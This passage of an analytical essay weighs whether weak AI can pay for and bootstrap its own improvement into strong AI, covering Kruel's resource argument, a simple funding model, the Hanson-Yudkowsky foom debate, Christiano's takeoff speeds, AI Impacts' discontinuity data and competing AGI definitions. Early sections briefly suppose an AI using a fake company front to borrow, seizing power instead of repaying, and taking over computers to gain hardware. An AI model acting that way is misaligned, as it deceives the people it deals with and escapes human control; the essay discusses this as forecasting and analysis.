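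Later in the same thread, Kruel put his argument in its strictest form, writing that the AI "can't acquire the resources that are necessary to acquire resources". This resembles a catch-22, but taken literally it would prevent any business from growing, since every business uses what it has to get more. Kruel also conceded that his post would be obsolete if advanced nanotechnology came first, so his argument was about the order in which technologies arrive. He did not claim that self-improvement could never recover the resources it uses.

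### Credit, company fronts and small steps

A commenter on the 2011 essay suggested that the AI could borrow. With a convincing business plan, or a fake company as a front, it might obtain a large share of the world's resources on credit and repay the money once it had improved. The commenter added that it might also seize power and not repay. This is a good answer to the central step of Kruel's argument, because a loan would let the AI pay for the improvement with what it earns from being more intelligent afterward. It would only have to persuade a lender that the improvement will work.

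Kruel's point about the difficulty of running companies applies to a secret AI with a false identity, but it is much weaker when the company is real. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a firm that asks investors to fund the improvement of its own tools. He noted that even a tiny chance of success might tempt them, given how much they could gain. The firm would not need to hide anything from its backers.

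Loosemore and Goertzel also discussed finance, in response to a list of possible bottlenecks by a researcher named Sandberg. The list began with economic growth and the availability of investment, and they argued that none of its items was likely to be a serious obstacle. But their intelligence explosion begins with a human-level machine, which would have little trouble attracting money. A catch-22 over funding would arise in the years before that machine exists, when investors have only a weaker system to evaluate.

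In other replies, people questioned how much the AI would need to buy. One reader of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* mentioned the possibility of a hardware overhang, in which far more computing power exists than an AI needs to run. The AI could then become more capable by spreading onto existing machines. LessWrong's *intelligence explosion* defines the process to include an AI using its intelligence to take over computers as well as rewriting its software. An AI that can acquire hardware this way improves itself while it gathers resources, so it doesn't need to finish one task before starting the other.

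Kruel also doubted that small improvements would add up to a large one. A reader replied that an AI might make small improvements fairly quickly, and that after a hundred of them it would be very powerful. That is plausible if each improvement leaves the AI with more resources for the next, but if each uses more resources than it brings in, a hundred of them leave the AI with less than it started with. The outcome therefore depends on how the resources gained and used change as the AI becomes more capable.

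### What a strict catch-22 needs

The resource argument can be rewritten so that it concerns AI below human level and ends in a true catch-22:

1. Improving an AI takes resources.
2. An AI must obtain them with the abilities it has before the improvement.
3. Below human level, an AI contributes nothing towards its own improvement, and nobody else pays for it.
4. Therefore an AI below human level never improves.

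The first premise is true, although some improvements require few resources. The second is true if the AI cannot borrow resources, but the same constraint is common in ordinary investment. A bakery that cannot borrow has to buy its second oven with earnings from the first, and bakeries do buy second ovens. Together, the premises show that the AI must use resources it already has for each step, but they don't establish how much it has.

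The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Kruel did not assert. He said that a general AI would gather resources slowly, and he expected people to develop AI to that point. Both halves of the premise are necessary, because a weak AI that earns money or does useful research can contribute to its own improvement, and a company or government can still pay people to improve one that does neither.

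The first half is a strong claim because "nothing" covers every kind of contribution. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions AI that has found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a calculation that AI systems perform constantly. These are minor, as the paper says, but they came from systems below human level.

The second half would have been easier to believe when AI had few commercial uses, though even then governments and companies paid for AI research. It can be true even if outsiders pay something, because an AI that costs more to run than it earns will still be stuck for as long as its earnings and their contributions together don't cover the cost.

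### A model of funding

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Yudkowsky, quotes a 2010 remark by Sandberg about the "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. The question of whether an AI can afford to improve is narrower, and a simple equation is enough to explore it:

dC/dt = (h + g(C) − u)/c

C is the AI's capability as a percentage of human level, and t is time in months. Each month, the AI's backers give it h units of money, it earns g(C), and it costs u to run. The remainder goes into improvement, which costs c per percentage point. Here h is money, not people's own research progress as in dI/dt = h + a(I). When the sum in brackets is negative, nothing is left for improvement, and somebody has to cover the loss or switch the AI off.

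Suppose that an AI earns one unit a month for each percentage point of human-level capability it has, so that g = C. Running the AI costs 40 units a month, each point of improvement costs 10 units, and the AI starts at 20% of human level. Its break-even point, the capability at which it earns as much as it costs to run, is C = 40.

Left to itself, the AI earns 20 units a month, costs 40, and can't improve. Now suppose a backer provides 30 a month. After the AI has covered its running costs it has 10 left over, which is enough for one point of improvement. The next month it earns slightly more and can improve slightly faster. Its capability follows the curve

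C = 10 + 10e^(t/10)

and it reaches the break-even point after about 11 months and human level after about 22. The table compares this with other cases.

| Monthly income below human level | Outside funding per month | What happens from C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to C | 0 | Stuck, losing 20 a month |
| Equal to C | 30 | Breaks even after 11 months, reaches 100 after 22 |
| Equal to C | 50 | Breaks even after 5 months, reaches 100 after 13 |
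| None | 30 | Stuck, losing 10 a month |
| None | 50 | Reaches 100 after 80 months |

An AI whose income does not yet cover its running costs can therefore still improve if a backer covers the gap and also pays for improvement. The gap is 20 units a month at the start. A backer who gives exactly 20 a month keeps the AI at the same level forever, but one who gives 21 brings it to human level in about 44 months.

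The backer does not have to fund the AI all the way to human level. If the funding of 30 a month stops after about 14 months, when the AI reaches C = 50, the AI earns 10 more than it costs and can pay for further improvement itself. It reaches human level about 18 months later. If the funding stops before C = 40, the AI again cannot pay for further improvement.

A single grant can have the same effect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares his test of computer-aided chip design to dropping $10,000 from the sky and seeing how the extra wealth changes the rate of output. In the funding model, a grant of 150 units spent at once on improvement raises the AI from 20 to 35, where it still loses money. A grant of 250 raises it to 45, from which it reaches human level without further help in about 25 months. By then it has a surplus of 60 units a month, so it could repay the 250, without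 interest, in a little over four months. The commenter's suggestion of credit would work this way, but the loan has to be large enough to take the AI past the break-even point, since a smaller one leaves it with a debt and no surplus to repay it.

The bottom two rows of the table assume the first half of the third premise, that the AI contributes nothing until it reaches human level. With 30 units a month from outside, it never improves. With 50, it has 10 left for improvement every month and gains one point a month for 80 months. The backer spends 4,000 units in total, compared with about 650 when the AI can earn as it goes. Investors accept a similarly long and expensive wait when they fund a new drug, which earns nothing until regulators approve it.

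A catch-22 therefore requires that income and outside funding together never exceed running costs at the level where the AI is stuck. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* studies equations of the form dA/dt = f(A), where A is capability, and calls the requirement that f(A) stay above zero at every level from the start the "positivity condition". To reach human level in the funding model, the AI has to satisfy this condition at every point from 20 to 100, so being profitable on average is not enough. An AI that earns well as a toy at C = 25 could still get stuck at C = 50 if it had become too expensive for a toy and was not yet reliable enough for anything else, unless a backer covered the shortfall.

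### Costs that rise with capability

The model's biggest simplification is that costs stay the same as the AI improves. Kruel expected them to rise. The two that might rise are c, the cost of each further improvement, and u, the cost of keeping the AI running.

Suppose c rises in proportion to capability, from 10 units a point at C = 20 to 50 at C = 100. With income equal to C and outside funding of 30, the AI breaks even after about 15 months instead of 11, and reaches human level after 51 months instead of 22. If c instead doubles with every 10 points, the last point costs about 2,500 units and the AI takes about 43 years to reach human level. A backer might well give up before then.

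The break-even point stays at C = 40 however steeply c rises, because the price of the next improvement does not affect whether the AI can cover its running costs. As long as it has money left over after those costs, it eventually saves enough for the improvement. Rising research costs can therefore make progress take decades instead of months without creating a catch-22. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar point about speed. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly, which rules out an explosion but does not stop growth.

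Running costs are a greater threat to self-improvement. Suppose that a more capable AI needs so much more computing power that its running cost, u, is always twice C. It costs 40 to run at C = 20, as before, but 200 at human level. Since its income is only equal to C, it never breaks even. With outside funding of 30, it improves more and more slowly as it approaches C = 30, which it never passes. To reach human level, it would need more than 100 units a month from outside. On these assumptions, self-improvement cannot pay for itself, and each gain in capability increases the outside funding the AI needs.

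Running costs can rise without having this effect. If u is 30 + C/2, it again starts at 40 but rises only half as fast as income. The break-even point moves from 40 to 60. With funding of 30 a month, the AI breaks even after about 22 months and reaches human level after about 32. The outcome depends on whether income rises faster than running costs, and Kruel gave no evidence that it would not. His remarks about rising costs mostly concern c.

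The AI may also come to need fewer resources to run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that some recent models treat the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it, so more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. If a programming improvement cut u from 40 to 20, the AI in the first example would break even at its starting level of C = 20. An improvement in efficiency therefore supplies some of the resources for the next improvement, whereas Kruel's argument assumes that the AI has to find resources in the outside world before it can improve.

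An AI's income also depends on the job it does. A commenter on Kruel's 2011 essay compared a robot vacuum cleaner, which uses a few watts, with a power station. A program that needs a kilowatt to run and improves efficiency by 5% would be a waste in the vacuum cleaner but well worth having in the power station. The same AI can therefore be below its break-even point in one job and far above it in another, and it needs only one job above that point to get past the third premise.

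Developers can also copy an AI, as another commenter noted, so they pay for an improvement once and use it many times. Ten copies at C = 50 would earn a combined surplus of 100 units a month instead of 10, if there were enough work for all of them. Copying does not help an AI below the break-even point, because ten copies at C = 30 lose ten times as much as one.

Other assumptions in the model also make self-improvement look too easy. One is that the whole surplus goes into improvement, although the owners might prefer to keep some of it. Another is that the AI can buy capability one point at a time. If the smallest useful improvement were a jump of 20 points costing 200 units, the AI with funding of 30 would have to save its surplus of 10 a month for 20 months before it saw any benefit, compared with the 11 months it took to buy the same 20 points gradually.

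Finally, the model assumes that money buys capability immediately. An AI company with plenty of cash may have to wait years for a new chip factory or power station, and a larger surplus will not necessarily shorten the wait. This is probably the strongest remaining part of Kruel's case, because even if customers or investors provide the money, the AI may improve only as fast as these facilities can be built.

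## The view that weak AI grows into strong AI by degrees

Some writers expect AI to develop the way the chip industry did. Engineers built that industry over decades, using each generation of computers to help design the next, and customers paid for the chips along the way. In the equation dI/dt = h + a(I), these writers think the AI's contribution, a(I), is above zero far below human level and grows as AI takes over more of the work. If they are right, the second sentence of the puzzle is false, because no single step requires a strong AI.

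### Hanson's argument from economic growth

In 1998 Yudkowsky suggested that a seed AI would cross the threshold of self-sustaining improvement, which he called the "Transcend Point". In a mailing-list reply that September, Robin Hanson asked what could support such a forecast except other cases of growing intelligence. He was thinking of humans, who know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, although much of this ability lies in social organisation.

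Hanson did not conclude from that history that a single machine would set off an explosion. People try the easiest and most valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder to find just as people get better at finding them. Large, easy improvements are rare, and most growth comes from many small ones spread over the world economy. Hanson accepted that an AI could change its own thinking more easily than a person can. But economic growth also consists partly of finding easier ways to change things, and it has stayed gradual. He saw no reason why an isolated seed AI should have unusually many easy improvements available to it.

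Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question at length ten years later, in blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise by one AI. In a passage in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky says he means a rise over weeks or hours, to a level far above anything else around.

Hanson compared this to his imaginary firm that improves its own tools. The closest real example he could find was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, together with hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to make better ones and was years ahead of everyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse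 of modern software would have saved it. An effective tool requires thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part. Better tools changed what Engelbart's engineers could do, but their brains stayed the same, as human brains had throughout the history of science. An AI that understood its own design could improve the part of itself that does the improving, so he thought earlier growth rates were a poor guide. He also thought human thinking had so many visible flaws that correcting them would make the mental part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that seeing a flaw in something doesn't mean knowing how to build it, since he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

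By 2013 Hanson granted that the ability to redesign a mind would be a new factor in growth. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and that only the arrival of humans, farming and industry had suddenly and permanently raised the growth rate. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to produce a fourth such rise. This is a sensible starting point, but it rests on three cases and on treating self-redesign as one factor among dozens, which Yudkowsky disputed.

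Hanson's and Yudkowsky's probability estimates were closer than the tone of their debate suggests. The question was whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put the probability at less than 1% and Yudkowsky at more than 10%. Yudkowsky also expected that getting the AI to the critical point would take some years. Hanson's argument is strongest for those years, when an AI is still too weak to redesign itself and has to improve through the same small steps as any other technology.

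### A model in which machines take over jobs one at a time

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what a gradual path might look like. His model lines up every job in the economy from 0 to 1, in order of how large an advantage people have over computers. At position θ, one worker does as much as a(θ) computers. Employers choose whichever is cheaper, so at any moment there is a border job, b. Computers do every job below b, and people do every job above it. If there are M computers and H workers, then

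M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b)

As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and machines take over more jobs. There is "no special date" on which anyone invents machine intelligence. The computers also help the remaining workers, because each job is worth more when the other jobs are done well. Investors pay for new machines and recover the money from the wages the machines earn.

The transition can still be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, the price of computers halves every two years, and people's advantage is three times as large in the job at 0.75 as in the job at 0.25. Machines then go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters in four years, if output per person grows by 22% a year.

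The 22% growth rate follows from the falling price of computers. After four years, a computer costs a quarter of what it did. A worker in the new border job does the work of three times as many computers as a worker in the old one, so wages fall to three quarters of their old level. In the model, wages are proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. That share has dropped to a third of its old level, so output per person must be 2.25 times as high, which is four years of growth at about 22% a year.

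In a simpler version of the model, Hanson compared economic growth before and after machines can do human work. With settings he considered cautious, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. He also cited a projection from past growth that the economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, with large uncertainties. World output was still growing by only a few percent a year in 2026.

The model shows that an economy can pass from almost no machine labour to almost all machine labour without anyone first building a strong AI. It does not show that AI can improve itself, since computers get cheaper at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. It also assumes that people's advantage over computers rises smoothly from one job to the next. If that advantage instead rose a hundredfold between one job and the next, automation would stop there until computers were a hundred times cheaper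 relative to wages. At Hanson's rate, that would take about 13 years if wages stayed the same.

Hanson briefly tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that growth feeds back on itself. Reducing the weight of human labour in production only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.241, cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth was no longer possible and the economy kept accelerating. He based his main conclusions on the version without this feedback, so that readers would not suspect they came from a peculiarity of the model.

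### Christiano's slightly worse machine

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons from how people build things, whereas Hanson reasoned from the history of economies. He argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any transformative AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost the same rate of growth and almost as much military power as the better AI.

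The same argument applies to each earlier stage, back to weak AI. Before an AI can do everything a researcher does, there will be one that does most of it but needs help with the hardest parts. Before that, there will be one that writes code under close supervision. If each is worth nearly as much as the next, each will have customers. Christiano says in a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

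Christiano defines a slow takeoff by how long the world economy takes to double. A complete four-year period in which output doubles must come before the first one-year period in which it does, and an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

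"Slow" here means slow only compared with foom. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in eight years it has to grow at 9% a year, in four years at 19%, and in two years at 41%. Suppose one doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first one-year doubling would then start six years after the four-year doubling began, and output would become infinite two years after that. Something would obviously stop this growth earlier, but most of the change would still happen within a decade.

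Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson. He predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects AI to be significantly superhuman within another year.

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a foom would probably be quick, but he wrote that his core argument would hold even if it took two years. A two-year foom is not much faster than Christiano's four-year doubling. The two differ more in what comes before, because Christiano expects powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

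### Little warning from the economy

Christiano had also argued that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. The effects come early only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's more important objection is that the abilities that matter most may arrive while AI still has little visible effect on the economy. AI raises output only when somebody puts it to work, and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. Some need a regulator's permission first. An AI can become more capable much faster than that. Its developers might also keep it secret. When Hanson pointed out in 2008 that a two-year foom might give the world a year to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky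 replied that two years of secrecy was "hardly unheard-of".

A serious problem with Christiano's definition is that it can count a takeoff as fast even if AI's abilities rose smoothly. By 2026 AI was changing how programmers and researchers worked, but world output was far from doubling in four years, so if a very powerful AI appeared soon, it would meet the definition of a fast takeoff.

His argument about slightly worse versions holds up better, at least as an answer to the bootstrapping problem. To help produce strong AI, weak AI only has to be useful to the people who build the next version, or earn them money. It doesn't have to double the world economy. A company with sales of $100 billion a year could pay for a great deal of research, though its sales would be less than 0.1% of world output.

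### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts has tried to check Christiano's appeal to history. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record output for a type of machine was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress. The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

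Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced them all, as Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
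- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

On average, such jumps supplied about 14% of the total progress in a trend. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit for similar technologies. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate review of 50 technologies, the reviewer judged that 12 had a big discontinuity and supposed that a third of those, or 8% of the 50, might pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

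A jump in one measurement does not always mean a jump in usefulness. The first telegraph cable carried a short message across the ocean at a speed about 2,000 years ahead of the trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT for their weight, whereas earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half of TNT's power to twice its power. Yet the researchers found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper for the same explosive effect. Jumps were also more common in features of products, such as the size of ships (4.6 per trend), than in everything else (0.7 per trend). Christiano's argument depends on usefulness, so these findings support it more than the list of ten events might suggest.

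The transatlantic flight of 1919 fits his view less well. Until then ships had been the fastest way to cross, and Alcock and Brown flew about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles without landing. Once their range was long enough, those gradual gains in speed produced a sudden jump in how fast people could cross. Grace notes that anyone who tracked both speed and range for ballistic missiles could have predicted a similar jump. An AI might likewise get steadily better at research while remaining too unreliable to complete a project alone, and then quickly become useful as an independent researcher.

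AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI itself. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that was an important advance in image recognition, was also only a few years ahead, though AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. Two trends are a small sample, and a jump on an AI benchmark depends partly on what the test measures.

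Measuring jumps in years of previous progress causes a larger difficulty. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as an enormous jump partly because the previous record had taken thousands of years to rise from five metres to thirteen. AI progresses much faster. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a hundredfold improvement overnight equals less than seven years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate jump, which starts at ten years. To count as large, the improvement would have to exceed a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The study is therefore good evidence that leaps equivalent to a century of progress are uncommon, but a dangerous leap in AI could be far too small to appear in it.

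### Self-improvement with losses

Both sides of the 2008 debate were arguing about machines that did not yet exist. By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the work of building their successors, and the gradual view described how laboratories already worked as well as what might come later. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI taking over one research task after another, from reviewing the literature to suggesting hypotheses and designing experiments. On this account, the old picture of recursive self-improvement was right about the outcome but wrong that a single mind would improve itself. This is close to what Hanson wrote in 1998, except that the community of small improvers now includes AI systems.

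The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also accepts that self-improvement has begun, but he doubts that it will lead to a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he writes that recursive self-improvement would require models to keep improving themselves and their successors, each round to bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions and make progress closer to linear than exponential.

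Part of the friction comes from the kind of research AI can automate. An AI agent can run experiments to lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful to people. Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together, which is harder than improving one number. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but says the technology never changed his job.

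He also expects less and less benefit from adding agents. One researcher might gain a lot from three or four agents that work in parallel, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

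If 90% of a research project can be shared among agents, 30 agents make it about 7.7 times as fast and 300 agents about 9.7 times. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. In Lambert's account, that tenth includes the judgment of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. Disputes over computing power slow the project further, because people still decide who gets it.

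The limit from Amdahl's law holds only while p, the share of the work that AI can speed up, stays the same. If a better model can take over some of the judgment, p rises, and at 99% the limit is a hundredfold speedup. Lambert expects AI to take over engineering and then basic model research, but he sees no simple step from there to discovering a new approach to AI. His forecast therefore depends mainly on the last part of the job remaining human for a few years. Later measurements of research speed at leading laboratories give conflicting evidence about how well the forecast is holding up.

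Even if Lambert is right, his argument does not restore the catch-22. An AI that loses efficiency with every round still contributes something, so a(I) is above zero. He thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers, which many people would call human-level AI, and that it could reach that level without an intelligence explosion.

### The next step

The gradual view is weakest in assuming that the next step will be as affordable as the previous ones. Christiano's argument makes this plausible, but only if a slightly worse AI is worth nearly as much at every stage. An aeroplane that can fly 1,500 miles is only slightly worse than one that can fly 1,600, but it is no use for a non-stop crossing of the Atlantic. Aeroplanes continued to improve through that stage because people wanted them for other things. Alcock and Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, and wartime spending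 had funded much of its development. Weak AI also needs other uses at each stage, and there may not always be one.

The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure even though each earlier increase in ship size had been affordable, so a shipbuilder who relied on that record would have had no warning. British warships had been growing so fast that extending the trend would have predicted infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel then built a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It worked, but its cargo holds were never full, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

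## How the definition of strong AI shapes the argument

No simple measurement can confirm that an AI is strong. Laboratories, forecasters and critics define strong AI differently, and part of the disagreement about bootstrapping comes from these different definitions.

### Definitional and causal thresholds

A definitional threshold is a line somebody draws on a scale by choosing a word or a test. An exam board creates one when it sets the pass mark at 50, although a candidate with 49 marks knows about as much as one with 51. A causal threshold is a level at which the course of events changes, whatever anyone calls it. Yudkowsky's ladder has one at the rung where an AI could keep climbing without its programmers' help.

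The second sentence of the catch-22 mixes the two. It uses "strong AI", a term that people define by breadth, to make a claim about what it takes to improve an AI. That makes it easy to slide from "not yet strong AI" to "unable to do what strong AI does":

1. A strong AI could improve AI.
2. This system is not a strong AI.
3. Therefore this system cannot improve AI.

Even if strong AI could improve AI systems, it doesn't follow that only strong AI could. If strong AI has to match people at everything, a system that lacks a single ability doesn't qualify, and that ability may have little to do with AI research. For example, a program that writes excellent code but cannot follow the plot of a film is not strong AI, yet it might still find a faster way to train its successor.

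The opposite mistake is to assume that any system general enough to count as strong AI could do AI research. Loosemore and Goertzel's household servant is a counterexample.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* makes the same distinction, saying that the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign itself. It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the company did not yet have self-improving AI but did have "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The puzzle's three sentences leave out such a system because they divide AI into strong AI, which can do the work, and all other AI, which cannot.

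### What a vague boundary implies

Even if strong AI has no real boundary, it does not follow that nothing can depend on reaching it, as the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, shows.

The catch-22 can draw false support from the same reasoning as the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not make it a heap, so it seems that even a million grains are not a heap. Similarly, no single small improvement turns weak AI into strong AI, so it seems that no series of small improvements ever could.

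Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know. Others think that "this is a heap" can be partly true, so that each step loses a little truth and the losses add up. Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. So the lack of an obvious line between weak and strong AI is no reason to think that weak AI cannot become strong AI.

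Even if the term "strong AI" has no exact boundary, something important may still change on the way to it. If someone pours dry sand onto a table, nobody can say which grain turns it into a heap. But the sides get steeper until they reach an angle of about 34 degrees, and then the sand starts to slide. That threshold depends on the slope, not on the number of grains. An AI's ability to keep improving itself might likewise depend on something that no definition of strong AI measures, such as how often it notices its own mistakes.

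### Definitions and the paths they imply

Some definitions are pass or fail. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Under this definition, the path to AGI is a single step, and a system that can do 95% of those tasks does not qualify. Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reported that Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Someone who agreed with Legg about what every future system will be able to do could still give "AGI" a much lower probability if they defined it as matching the best scientists.

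Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a staircase instead. Their *Levels of AGI* grades performance against skilled adults:

- "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" systems the 99th.
- "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

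The paper grades narrow and general systems separately. In 2023 it placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the highest level of narrow AI. It defined competent AGI as competent performance on most cognitive tasks, not necessarily all, and considered this level the closest match to what people had usually meant by AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) scores AI systems by percentage. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, scored 57%. Under this definition the path to AGI looks continuous, but the paper acknowledges that the total can mislead. Both models scored zero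 for storing new long-term memories, and a system that scored 90% overall but zero on this ability would resemble a person with amnesia.

Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and so is adding them up. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". This is a fair objection to the total score and to the I in dI/dt = h + a(I), which treats capability as one number. It's less of a problem for the separate scores, because whether a model can do arithmetic or remember last week doesn't depend on how we define intelligence.

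Economic definitions of strong AI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that, for their contract, AGI would mean systems that could earn OpenAI about $100 billion in profit. Under that test, an unchanged system could become AGI because demand for it rose.

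Automation also changes the prices that economic measures rely on. Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, each bringing in 50 units a year. Machines take over one, and competition cuts the price of the same work to 5. Machines then do half of all work by value at the old prices, but only 5/55, or about 9%, at the new ones. If a forecaster recalculated the share every year at current prices, machines could take over one job after another without ever doing "most economically valuable work".

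Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread like other technologies, reject the search for a threshold that marks the arrival of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate strategic consequences. They argue that AGI would have neither property, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and because adoption would take years or decades. In their view, people might recognise AGI only long after it had arrived.

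Their argument is convincing for the economy as a whole, where adoption is the slow part. But they also claim that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, and slow adoption in hospitals and factories doesn't establish that. An AI laboratory can use a new model the day it finishes training, without having to satisfy a regulator or persuade customers. "AGI" is a poor name for a causal threshold for self-improvement, but such a threshold could still exist, and it would take effect in the laboratory first.

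### One system under three definitions

A system could score 78% under *A Definition of AGI* without being able to store new memories. The paper scores each of ten abilities out of 10, where 10 is the level of a well-educated adult. This hypothetical system scores 10 for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and speed. It scores 9 for reasoning about new problems, 8 for working memory, 8 for hearing, 7 for vision and 6 for recalling what it has learned. It scores 0 for storing new memories, so it retains nothing from one session to the next.

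Suppose also that a typical person scores at least 6 on everything, and that jobs the system can finish alone in one session and do better than people account for 60% of all wages. Engineers then give it a lasting memory that scores 8, which raises its share of work to 75%.

| Definition | What decides | Before the new memory | After the new memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | The weakest ability | Not AGI | AGI |
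| *A Definition of AGI* | The average ability | 78% | 86% |
| OpenAI's charter | The share of paid work | AGI (60%) | AGI (75%) |

Before the change, the system is strong AI by the charter's definition but not by Legg's, and it is 22 points short by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. With the new memory, strong AI arrives suddenly by one of these last two definitions, and the system makes a modest gain by the other. Its status under the charter doesn't change, because it already qualified. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether strong AI arrived suddenly.

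None of the three verdicts settles whether the system can help to improve AI. Even without the memory, it could design an experiment, run it and write the result to a file that it reads in its next session. A laboratory would find that clumsy but useful. a(I) depends on how the abilities combine in research, and an average, a minimum or a share of wages can each hide that.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

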